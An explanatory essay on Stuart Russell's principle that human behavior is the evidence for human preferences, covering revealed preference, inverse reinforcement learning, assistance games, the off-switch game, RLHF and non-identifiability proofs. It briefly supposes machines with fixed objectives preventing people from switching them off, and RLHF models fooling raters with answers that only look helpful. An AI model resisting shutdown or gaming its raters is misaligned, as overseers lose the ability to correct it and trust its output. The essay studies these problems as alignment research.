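# Russell's Third Principle: Human Behavior as the Source of Evidence about Human Preferences

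## What the third principle claims

Russell's third principle is a claim about how a machine could find out what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell states it in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of machines more capable than their makers: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." The principle belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. It also relates to an older debate in economics over whether people's choices show what they prefer.

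Russell starts from the way engineers usually build AI systems, which he calls the standard model. People write down an objective, and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. This works while the machine is weak, or while its task is isolated from the rest of the world, as chess is. It goes wrong when the objective leaves something out. In one of Russell's examples, a household robot has to feed the children and finds the refrigerator empty. It has information about the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat without any malfunction. A more capable machine would pursue the same bad objective more thoroughly, if necessary by preventing people from switching it off. Shouting at it would not help, because a machine that treats its objective as complete has nothing to learn from protests.

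### The three principles

Russell's remedy is to stop writing the objective into the machine. His first principle makes the realization of human preferences the machine's only aim, so it places no intrinsic value on its own survival. Under the second, the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. The third identifies human behavior as the source of evidence about them. Russell offers all three as a design guide for researchers and developers, and says they are not laws for AI systems to follow. He adds in a note that their resemblance to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics is a coincidence.

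Russell gives the third principle two purposes. The first is to connect the phrase "human preferences" to something a machine can observe. Preferences are outside the machine and it cannot observe them directly, so Russell assumes that people's choices depend on them in some way, possibly a very complicated one. In his view, a supposed preference that made no difference to any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably not be a preference at all. His other purpose is a practical one. A machine with no information about what people want could not help them, while one that learns from their choices can help them more over time.

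Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a further reason why uncertainty needs a source of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine sees a 60 percent chance that its owner values sausage pizza at 10 and pineapple pizza at 0, and a 40 percent chance of the reverse. If it can never learn more, it may as well average these values, which makes sausage worth 6 and pineapple 4. It then serves sausage every night, exactly as it would with a fixed objective. But if the owner's behavior can reveal which pizza they prefer, averaging is a mistake, because a single reliable observation raises the expected value of dinner from 6 to 10. Russell therefore says the main difference between his model and the standard one is that information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running. Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance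 games, the subject of the next section, model this flow mathematically.

### Preferences and behavior in Russell's sense

Russell uses both "behavior" and "preferences" more broadly than everyday English does. To explain preferences, he asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing a possible future life in such detail that watching it amounts to living it. After seeing both, a person could say which life they prefer, or that they are indifferent. A person's preferences are their ranking of complete futures of this kind. Each person has their own ranking, which takes in everything they might care about, including other people's welfare, however far ahead it lies. *If We Succeed* (2022) gives the technical version, "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is any gamble with known or estimated odds. For example, someone who decides to become a librarian is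 choosing a range of possible futures, some more likely than others.

The term "behavior" is equally broad. The 2022 essay lists choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance and permissions, as well as artifacts and social structures. To show how artifacts can be evidence of preferences, the book imagines an alien who visits Earth while all the humans are away on holiday. The alien could infer from carpets that people like soft, warm surfaces, and from vases standing in the middle of tables that people don't want them to fall and break. Written records also count, even Sumerian accounts of copper ingots traded for barley.

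Russell does not ask machines to take the human record at face value, since it includes propaganda, fiction and honest error. Machines can also learn from behavior without copying it. A machine that watches an official take bribes to pay for his children's schooling should conclude that he badly wants them educated, and should look for ways to help him do that without harming anyone else.

### Evidence, sole evidence, or the thing itself

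Readers can easily mistake the principle for a stronger claim. The weakest of three related claims is that behavior is evidence of preferences. A stronger one is that behavior is the *only* evidence of preferences. The strongest is that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, in which case there is nothing behind the choices for them to be evidence of.

Russell clearly holds the modest claim, but his book contains a counterexample to the claim that behavior is the sole evidence. He has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people find sublime and others compare to sewage, and he does not know whether he would like it. He could eat some, or he could compare his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters. A robot that detected a strong genetic aversion in its owner might be able to predict her dislike before she had tried the fruit. DNA is not behavior, but the principle probably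 still holds because it calls behavior the "ultimate" source of information. Although Russell does not spell this out, a gene carries information about durian only because somebody has already observed which of its carriers enjoy the fruit. The same would apply to brain scans.

The boldest claim has a history in economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, economists largely agreed until the late nineteenth century that people choose in pursuit of pleasure. Nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists gradually replaced it with bare rankings of options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, which would remove mental states from the theory. His proposal led to revealed preference theory. In its simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they choose X from some set of options that also contains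 Y. The resulting ranking makes sense only if choices are consistent. Someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y and reject X when both are available again.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made two arguments against the link between choice and preference. He argued that people often act out of commitment, meaning tradition, habit or moral rules, rather than concern for their own welfare, so a ranking drawn from their choices cannot also serve as a record of what is good for them. He also argued that the set of options can change what a choice means. In the encyclopedia's example, a polite dinner guest named Erna takes nothing when her options are the last apple in the bowl or nothing, but takes the apple when her options are an apple, an orange or nothing. Her choices break the consistency condition without being irrational.

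Like most economists, Russell does not fully accept Samuelson's view. He rejects the identification of preferences with the choices people actually make, writing that choices between sketchily described options are indirect evidence of preferences and "not constitutive" of them. He is still closer to Samuelson than this suggests, because the test with the two films is itself a choice, though an imaginary one made with complete information.

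This helps Russell with Sen's examples, but it has drawbacks. Preferences in his sense cover everything a person cares about, so acting on a commitment can express a preference. A machine that satisfies someone's preferences may then leave that person worse off. Erna's choices also become consistent once the options are whole futures, because a future in which she takes her host's last apple differs from one in which she leaves some fruit behind. But anyone can make almost any set of choices look consistent by describing the options finely enough, and the more freedom an observer has to do this, the less the observer can learn from the choices alone.

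A woman buys a pack of cigarettes every day and tells her friends that she wants to quit. If preferences are only patterns of choice, and choice means what she buys, then she prefers to smoke, and a helpful machine should keep her supplied. If behavior is evidence of preferences, her words also count, as do the nicotine patches in her drawer and her request that a friend hide her lighter. This evidence conflicts, and a machine would need some account of how craving, habit and the people around her shape each piece of it before weighing them. She may, for instance, talk of quitting mainly because her friends expect it. A blood test could help show how far nicotine drives her purchases, but interpreting it also depends on evidence from behavior, because doctors know what such a test means only from studying how smokers behave and what they report.

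The smoker is a hard case even for the modest claim. The section *Preferences* in an online AI safety textbook distinguishes the preferences people state, those that others infer from their choices, and those they would hold with perfect information and judgment. Russell's films are closest to the third kind, but no machine can show them to her. Russell suggested to Quanta Magazine that machines could also learn people's "meta-preferences", their views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. The smoker may object to the way nicotine gave her the craving, which would be a reason to give her words more weight than her purchases, but a machine would still have to infer that objection from what she says and does.

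### The argument in five premises

Russell does not set out his reasoning as a numbered argument, but it has roughly this form:

1. People have preferences about the future.
2. These preferences lie in people and not in machines, so a machine must learn them from evidence.
3. What people do depends on their preferences, however indirectly.
4. So what people do is evidence of their preferences.
5. With a workable human model, this evidence is enough to act on.

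A human model is an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behavior. Statement 4 follows from the three before it, but it is a weak claim because it would hold even if behavior carried only a little information. Building something on the principle also requires premise 5, and how much evidence is enough depends on the action. Ordering the wrong pizza on little evidence does little harm, but wrongly changing someone's medical treatment could do much more. The main technical challenges to premise 5, both discussed in later sections, are a proof that the same behavior fits many different preferences and the fact that people make mistakes.

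Another challenge to Premise 1 is that people's preferences may be inconsistent. Russell calls the notion of a preference an idealization. He claims only that an adult has "roughly consistent preferences over future lives", and he accepts that some people's preferences are circular, as when someone likes plain pizza better than pineapple, sausage better than plain, and pineapple better than sausage. Whichever of the three that person gets, they would prefer another. A machine can still satisfy the consistent part of their preferences, such as a preference for any pizza over none.

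### Incommensurable values

A deeper doubt is whether a single ranking exists at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes choices between options that are good or bad in such different ways that it makes no sense to call either one better. Its example is someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have what the paper calls a preferential gap, neither preferring one option nor valuing the two equally. If the person were indifferent, an extra hundred dollars on one side would decide the matter, but with a preferential gap it would not. Russell's test with the films doesn't allow for such gaps, since the viewer must either prefer one life or be indifferent.

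Some such gaps are only ignorance, and Russell could argue that all of them are. He cannot rank durian before tasting it, but he can afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete rankings that a person can complete in exactly one way, perhaps by learning or reflecting more, from those with several possible completions and those with none. Someone who must choose between the death of one friend and the deaths of two acquaintances may be unable to rank the outcomes however long they think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

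A better reply gives up completeness and keeps the rest of the argument. A machine does not need a full ranking to be useful. It can choose an option that no available alternative beats, and such an option always exists as long as the person's preferences do not run in circles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves recommend formal tools for this, including a separate score for each kind of value, or a range of numbers instead of a single one, so that the system shows which choices are hard. As a fallback, Russell argues that to avoid catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when someone describes it to them in full detail.

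So incommensurability weakens premise 1 without destroying it. "Maximize", in Russell's first principle, has no clear meaning where the ranking has gaps, and someone, presumably the person concerned, has to make the choices that fall in those gaps. Behavior also becomes harder to interpret as evidence. A machine that watches the person in the example emigrate cannot tell whether they preferred to go or simply had to pick something.

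Critics sometimes raise a version of this objection about differences *between* people. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Nathan Gardels printed Russell's response to an essay stressing the variety of the world's beliefs and cultures. Russell wrote that nobody he knows in the field wants to install one universal set of values, and that his own proposal has machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences. Where those preferences conflict, someone must make trade-offs, whether an AI system or the United Nations. This answers the charge of imposing uniformity, but it doesn't address the would-be emigrant, whose conflict is internal.

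### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a second objection, which would hold even if everyone's ranking were complete. They argue that a preference records that someone ranks one option above another but leaves out why. People construct preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, and those preferences change with time and context. A machine that has only the ranking will therefore be bad at predicting what a person would endorse in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

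Most of this bears on Russell's first principle, which says what the machine should pursue. The third still applies, in an altered form, because a machine would have to find out what people mean by honesty and which standards they have agreed on. It would learn both from what people say, write and negotiate, which is all behavior in Russell's sense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone carry enough information about such concepts, and they look to language models, which learn much of the meaning of evaluative words from human text, also a form of behavior.

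One part of the objection does challenge premise 1. If people build their preferences at the moment of choosing, the two films might create a ranking that didn't exist before. Russell holds that there is already a fact about which life a person would prefer, "based on who you are now", just as there is about whether they will like durian. This is plausible for the taste of a fruit but much less certain for a choice between two careers or two countries, and Russell offers no separate argument for those cases.

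### Three terms for what follows

Formal work on the third principle represents a person's preferences with a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each situation and action. The value of a whole course of events is usually the sum of these numbers over time. A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation. *Regret* is the value an agent loses by not following the best possible policy, as measured by a given reward function. If the best policy would earn 10 on average and the agent's policy earns 7, the agent's regret is 3.

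## How a machine could learn preferences from behavior

In reinforcement learning, somebody supplies a reward function and the machine finds, through trial and error, a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine instead observes an agent's behavior and infers a reward function that would explain it. Russell introduced the idea in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng presented three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists had been working on a closely related problem since the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields.

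A machine could also just copy the agent's behavior without inferring what the agent wants. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) recounts Russell's objection that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. Suppose a commuter drives over the same bridge every morning. If the bridge closes, a machine that has only copied the route is stuck, but one that has learned how the commuter weighs time against tolls can find another way to work.

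### Inferring a reward function

Ng and Russell model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each situation leads to each possible next situation. The machine is given all of this but not the rewards. It assumes that the agent acts optimally, so in every situation the action the agent took must be worth at least as much as any alternative, counting later rewards.

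Each of these comparisons rules out some reward functions. Many remain, including one that assigns zero to everything, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule of thumb that picks a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

Later versions of the method have worked on a large scale. Arora and Doshi describe a project that inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of a flight, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced maneuvers. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to infer how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The recommended routes were 16 to 24 percent better by the engineers' measure.

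### Allowing for imperfect choices

People don't always pick their best option. If a machine assumes that they do, it will rule out a preference for coffee after seeing someone choose tea once. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir addressed this by assigning a probability to every candidate reward function instead of looking for a single answer. The machine starts with a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns before observing any behavior. It also needs a human model, which gives the probability of each action if a particular reward function is the true one. After each observation, the machine updates by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the observed action under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

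The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total reward under R that the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. The sum runs over every available action b. The higher the rationality parameter β, the more reliably the person picks the best action.

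Suppose a machine is considering two hypotheses, that a person prefers coffee to tea by 1 or that they prefer tea to coffee by 1. It starts at even odds, with β at 1. The formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person will choose coffee if the first hypothesis is true, and a 27 percent chance if the second is. When the person chooses coffee, the odds on the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which takes its probability from 50 to 73 percent. Three coffees in a row multiply the odds by 2.7 three times, to about 20 to 1, or 95 percent. If the person then chose tea, the odds would fall by the same factor, back to where they were after two coffees.

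These numbers depend heavily on β. With β at 3, one coffee is enough to reach 95 percent. With β at 0, the modeled person chooses at random, so coffee is equally likely under both hypotheses and the machine stays at even odds however many cups it observes. β sets the strength of the link between preferences and behavior that the third principle relies on.

The same formula is standard in economics, but Rawat and Rust point out that economists explain the randomness differently. Ramachandran and Amir treat a surprising choice as a mistake, whereas economists assume the person chose correctly for a reason the observer could not see, such as a sore throat that made tea more appealing that day. Both explanations can fit the same record of choices but call for different help. If choosing tea was a mistake, a helpful machine might have suggested coffee, but if the person had a sore throat, it should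 have made the tea.

### Why watching is not enough

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper that Russell co-wrote, identifies two flaws in a simple way of following the third principle, in which a machine watches people, infers their reward function and acts on it. One is that the machine would adopt the human's reward function as its own. A robot that learned from watching people in the morning that they want coffee would then try to get coffee for itself, which nobody wants. This is easily fixed by giving the machine the goal of maximizing the *human's* reward, which matches Russell's first principle.

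The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if alone, and someone who acts efficiently is often a poor teacher. A person who quickly makes a cup of coffee shows a robot very little about what to do when the beans run out or someone leaves the pot on the heat. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try to make a cup itself. Plain IRL allows none of this, because it treats the person only as a source of data and the machine only as an observer.

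### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the human and the robot as players in a game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, on what each player does, and on θ (theta), a number or list of numbers that describes the human's preferences. At the start, both know how likely each possible value of θ is, but only the human learns the actual value. They then act, and each sees what the other does.

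In this setup, both players get more reward if the robot knows θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though neither goal is written into the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies uses only the current situation and the robot's current probabilities for θ, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. Such a pair is still usually very hard to compute.

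### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's main example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to act this way would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples look worth 67.5 and 50 of each look worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. But to this human, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, less than the 50 that 50 of each would be worth.

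If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50, so the human has given up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

The same arithmetic shows when this is worthwhile. Making one of each brings a total of 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), so one of each is at least as good when 92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, or when θ is at least 41/92 (about 0.446). Making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ, so one of each is at least as good when θ is at most 51/92 (about 0.554). Between these limits the human should make one of each, while someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

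A robot that understands this will interpret the same actions differently. If the human chooses one of each, the robot can now infer that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. Choosing two staples used to show only that the human preferred staples, but now shows that the human prefers them strongly enough to want 90 more. The robot's best responses stay the same, so neither side has a reason to change its policy. What an action reveals about someone's preferences therefore depends on how that person expects the machine to interpret it, and on what the machine expects of the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations meant to teach, even if they do the task somewhat less well as a result.

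### Switching the machine off

Stopping a machine is also behavior, so it is also evidence about preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same four researchers, models a robot that has a plan but is unsure whether the human would want it. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Suppose, for example, that the robot estimates a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the human will allow the plan if it is good and press the switch if it is bad.

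So the robot does best by leaving the switch working, and if the human presses it, the robot learns that its plan was bad. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason to wait. The result depends on the robot's uncertainty, since a robot that was sure of its plan would gain nothing by waiting. It also depends on the human's judgment, because waiting is less useful the more often people press the switch by mistake.

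### From simulated people to real ones

The first test of these ideas was a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot moved around a grid where some places were worth more than others. A program playing the human steered the robot for the first half of each run. The robot then started from a random place and acted on what it had inferred. They sampled 500 reward functions for each setup, with either 3 or 10 features, and compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations. In the example they show, the expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Teaching demonstrations did better on every measure, including the robot's regret.

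They also varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that assumed random behavior learned nothing. When the robot assumed perfect rationality, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so it could not tell them apart.

Researchers had earlier solved assistance games only in small worlds with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. The human has to build a particular house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The assistant learns to predict both the plan and the human's next actions, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. It can also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed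 the others.

Sixteen people tried AssistanceZero. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human player. The order varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. This is good evidence that the method can work with real people, although the participants had a blueprint on the screen, which made their goal more fixed and exact than most human preferences.

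The study also compared different human models for training the assistant. The worst assistants came from two models that built far faster than people do, one that approximated Boltzmann rationality and one that simply tried to play as well as possible. After five minutes, the Boltzmann-type model had finished 96 percent of a house on average, compared with 42 percent for real players. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of real players, based on recordings of just 18 sessions.

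### What the newest results assume about people

Two papers from July 2026 prove stronger results, but their methods require more of the human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many rounds in which the human's preference can change between rounds. In each round, the assistant sees what the human does, responds, and then sees how much reward the round produced. The human and assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, apart from a shortfall that becomes negligible per round over time. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most experts consider different turn out to be the same.

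This guarantee holds only if the human follows a learning algorithm that the researchers prescribe, which few people would do in practice. It also requires that the human's preferences not change in response to the assistant's actions, though they may change for other reasons. The paper proves that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) assumes a human who chooses actions to inform the robot. In its example, the human and robot are building a figure from four blocks and have already stacked two. One possible figure needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block and the robot places the last.

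Suppose the human wants both blocks at the side, but the robot initially gives that figure only a one in five chance. The human puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone reasons that someone who wanted the other figure would also have started at the side half the time. Its estimate rises to only one in three, so it finishes the wrong figure. Placing the third block on top would not have helped either, so the human has no way to prevent the mistake.

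Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot reasons that someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there first, because that would have shown which figure they wanted without extra effort. It therefore takes a block at the side as clear evidence that the person wants the other figure, and completes it correctly. But this inference is certain only if the person is perfectly rational, and the paper reports no trials with real people. If someone wanted a block on top but started at the side out of habit, this robot would complete the wrong figure, while the simpler robot would complete the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control, even when its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do.

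### Ratings as behavior

Developers of today's language models also learn preferences from behavior, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare two answers and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, assuming that people choose according to the Boltzmann formula. If β is 1 and one answer scores 1 point higher than the other, people should choose it 73 percent of the time, as in the coffee example. Developers then train the language model further to favor answers with high scores.

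RLHF differs from an assistance game in what the machine is trying to achieve and when it learns. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled, so RLHF can reward answers that only look helpful. It also tends to judge one response at a time, which gives a model little reason to ask a question now so that it can help better later. A language model can still pick up what a user wants during a conversation, but its training rewards came from earlier ratings, often by other people. In an assistance game, the machine's reward depends on what this user actually wants, so everything the user does remains evidence for as long as the machine is in use.

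Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might train a language model this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would have to work out the task over several turns of conversation, and another model would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would gain nothing, because the judge would check its work against the hidden task. But somebody would have to write those tasks in advance, and an assistant trained on them might do worse with users who don't yet know exactly what they want.

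## Why behavior alone does not determine preferences

In inverse reinforcement learning, more than one reward function usually fits what a person did. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and a machine can remove some of it by observing more behavior. The rest would remain even with a complete record of everything the person would ever do.

### Ambiguities that do little harm

Sometimes two reward functions differ only in their units. If someone's rewards for four situations are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 describe the same preferences, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 changes no choice in any environment. A machine can use either version and help equally well. Amin and Singh (2016) proved in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying all rewards by any positive number or adding any constant also changes no choice.

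A more troublesome ambiguity arises when different preferences lead to the same actions in the one environment the machine has observed. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller one, which the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. If the agent heads for y when x is far away and y is close, then y must be worth something, and the machine can estimate roughly how much from the distances.

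Amin and Singh also imagined an experimenter who can rearrange the agent's world at will. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of situations to find the agent's best and worst, then has the agent choose between each other situation and gambles between those two. If the agent is indifferent between getting a situation for sure and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best, that situation is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment can test many situations at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Amin and Singh admit that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings. Their method also requires an agent that always acts optimally.

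Assuming Boltzmann rationality also leaves preferences partly undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that in a fixed environment, behavior reveals rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential". This is like an extra value that the person gains on entering a situation and loses on leaving it. These gains and losses cancel out, so they don't affect the person's choices unless the environment changes.

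### Ambiguity about mistakes

People make mistakes, and allowing for them creates a problem that more observation cannot solve. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it informally in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano thought that nobody knew how such a machine could work out even roughly what the person wants. A machine that predicts people perfectly can imitate them, but to do better than they do, it needs information about which of their actions are mistakes, which the table does not contain.

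Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a *planner* p as whatever turns a person's reward function R into a policy, including all the person's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is a *decomposition* of the policy π if p(R) = π. The machine is given π and has to infer R.

Suppose someone always takes cake when the choice is cake or salad, and let rewards run from −1 to 1. At least four decompositions fit:

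| Possible person | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | −1 | Picks the option with the higher reward |
| Weak-willed salad-lover | −1 | 1 | Gives in to the sweeter option |
| Contrary salad-lover | −1 | 1 | Picks the option with the lower reward |
| Person with no preference | 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are |

The three people behave in the same way, but a helpful assistant would bring cake to the cake-lover and salad to both salad-lovers. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives, as the planner in the table's last row does.

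Changing the environment settled the question in the maze, but it does not help here, because someone who minimizes the negative of a reward function takes the same path through every possible maze as someone who maximizes the original. Asking the person does not help either, because a complete policy already includes everything they would say. Someone who says "I should have had the salad" could be expressing real regret or trying to seem health-conscious, and there are planners that fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

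### What the ambiguity could cost

Suppose an assistant has to choose this person's lunch. If it serves cake to a salad-lover, the person gets −1 instead of 1, a regret of 2, which is the largest possible. Serving salad to a cake-lover is equally bad. If the assistant flips a coin, the person gets 0 on average instead of 1, whichever food they prefer, so the regret is 1.

No other policy has a better worst case. If the assistant serves cake with probability q, a salad-lover's regret is 2q and a cake-lover's is 2(1 − q). These add up to 2, so at least one must be 1 or more.

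Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied machines that receive faulty information about their rewards. In one of their examples, a household robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. They proved that if the readings could be wrong in any way, the robot's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The reason is that for every reward function that fits the readings, the opposite one fits too, and whatever the robot gains under one, it loses under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to people by treating a person's behavior as a faulty signal of what would be best for them.

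The bound concerns only the worst case, so it gives the contrary salad-lover the same weight as the cake-lover, though few people would. A machine that assigned a one-in-a-million probability to someone being contrary could disregard that possibility, but it would need a reason to assign such a low probability.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this rule, Occam's razor, would lead a machine to a sensible decomposition. They measured an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object.

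Every decomposition contains the person's policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. So no decomposition can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd decompositions come close to this minimum, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code:

- An indifferent planner, which follows the policy whatever the rewards are, paired with a reward of 0 for everything.
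- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

A machine that accepted the indifferent planner as its model of a person would conclude that nothing matters to that person. If it accepted the greedy planner, it would conclude that the person never makes mistakes, so a smoker who talks of quitting really wants every cigarette. If it accepted the anti-greedy planner, it would conclude that everything the person does is a mistake.

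Ruling out these three would not be enough, because every sensible decomposition also has an opposite. Take any decomposition (p, R), and let −p be a planner that reverses the sign of the rewards it receives and then does what p would do. If it receives −R, it turns this back into R and produces the same policy:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing a sign takes very little code, so the two decompositions are about equally simple. A machine therefore cannot use simplicity to decide whether to give people what they want or the opposite.

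Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the problem remains if the measure of simplicity counts running time as well as program length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function would not help either, because at least one of the two is trivial in each absurd decomposition.

### What is proved and what is only argued

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. For example, the sensible decomposition would be very simple in a language that represented it with the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. There is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, but given such a language, they prove that the three absurd decompositions are among the simplest and that reversing both planner and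 reward function barely changes the complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible decomposition is more complex than the simplest ones (their Conjecture 9). It would have to describe every human bias exactly. For example, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and they ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition would also have to take a side on what is rational, although people disagree about this both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Finally, they point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behavior to preferences.

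These arguments make the conjecture plausible but not certain. Disagreement about rationality suggests that there are many sensible decompositions, and the simplest of them might still be short. Nobody can prove the conjecture without defining "sensible", and Armstrong and Mindermann expect that a good definition would already solve the original problem. But their main conclusion does not depend on the conjecture. If it is true, Occam's razor favors absurd decompositions over sensible ones. If it is false, the two kinds are about equally simple, so the razor still gives no reason to choose a sensible one.

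### How people understand one another

People work out one another's preferences every day, and they often agree. Armstrong's later post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, recounts an example Russell used to question how much the result matters in practice. In 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov had been trying to lose and had won by mistake.

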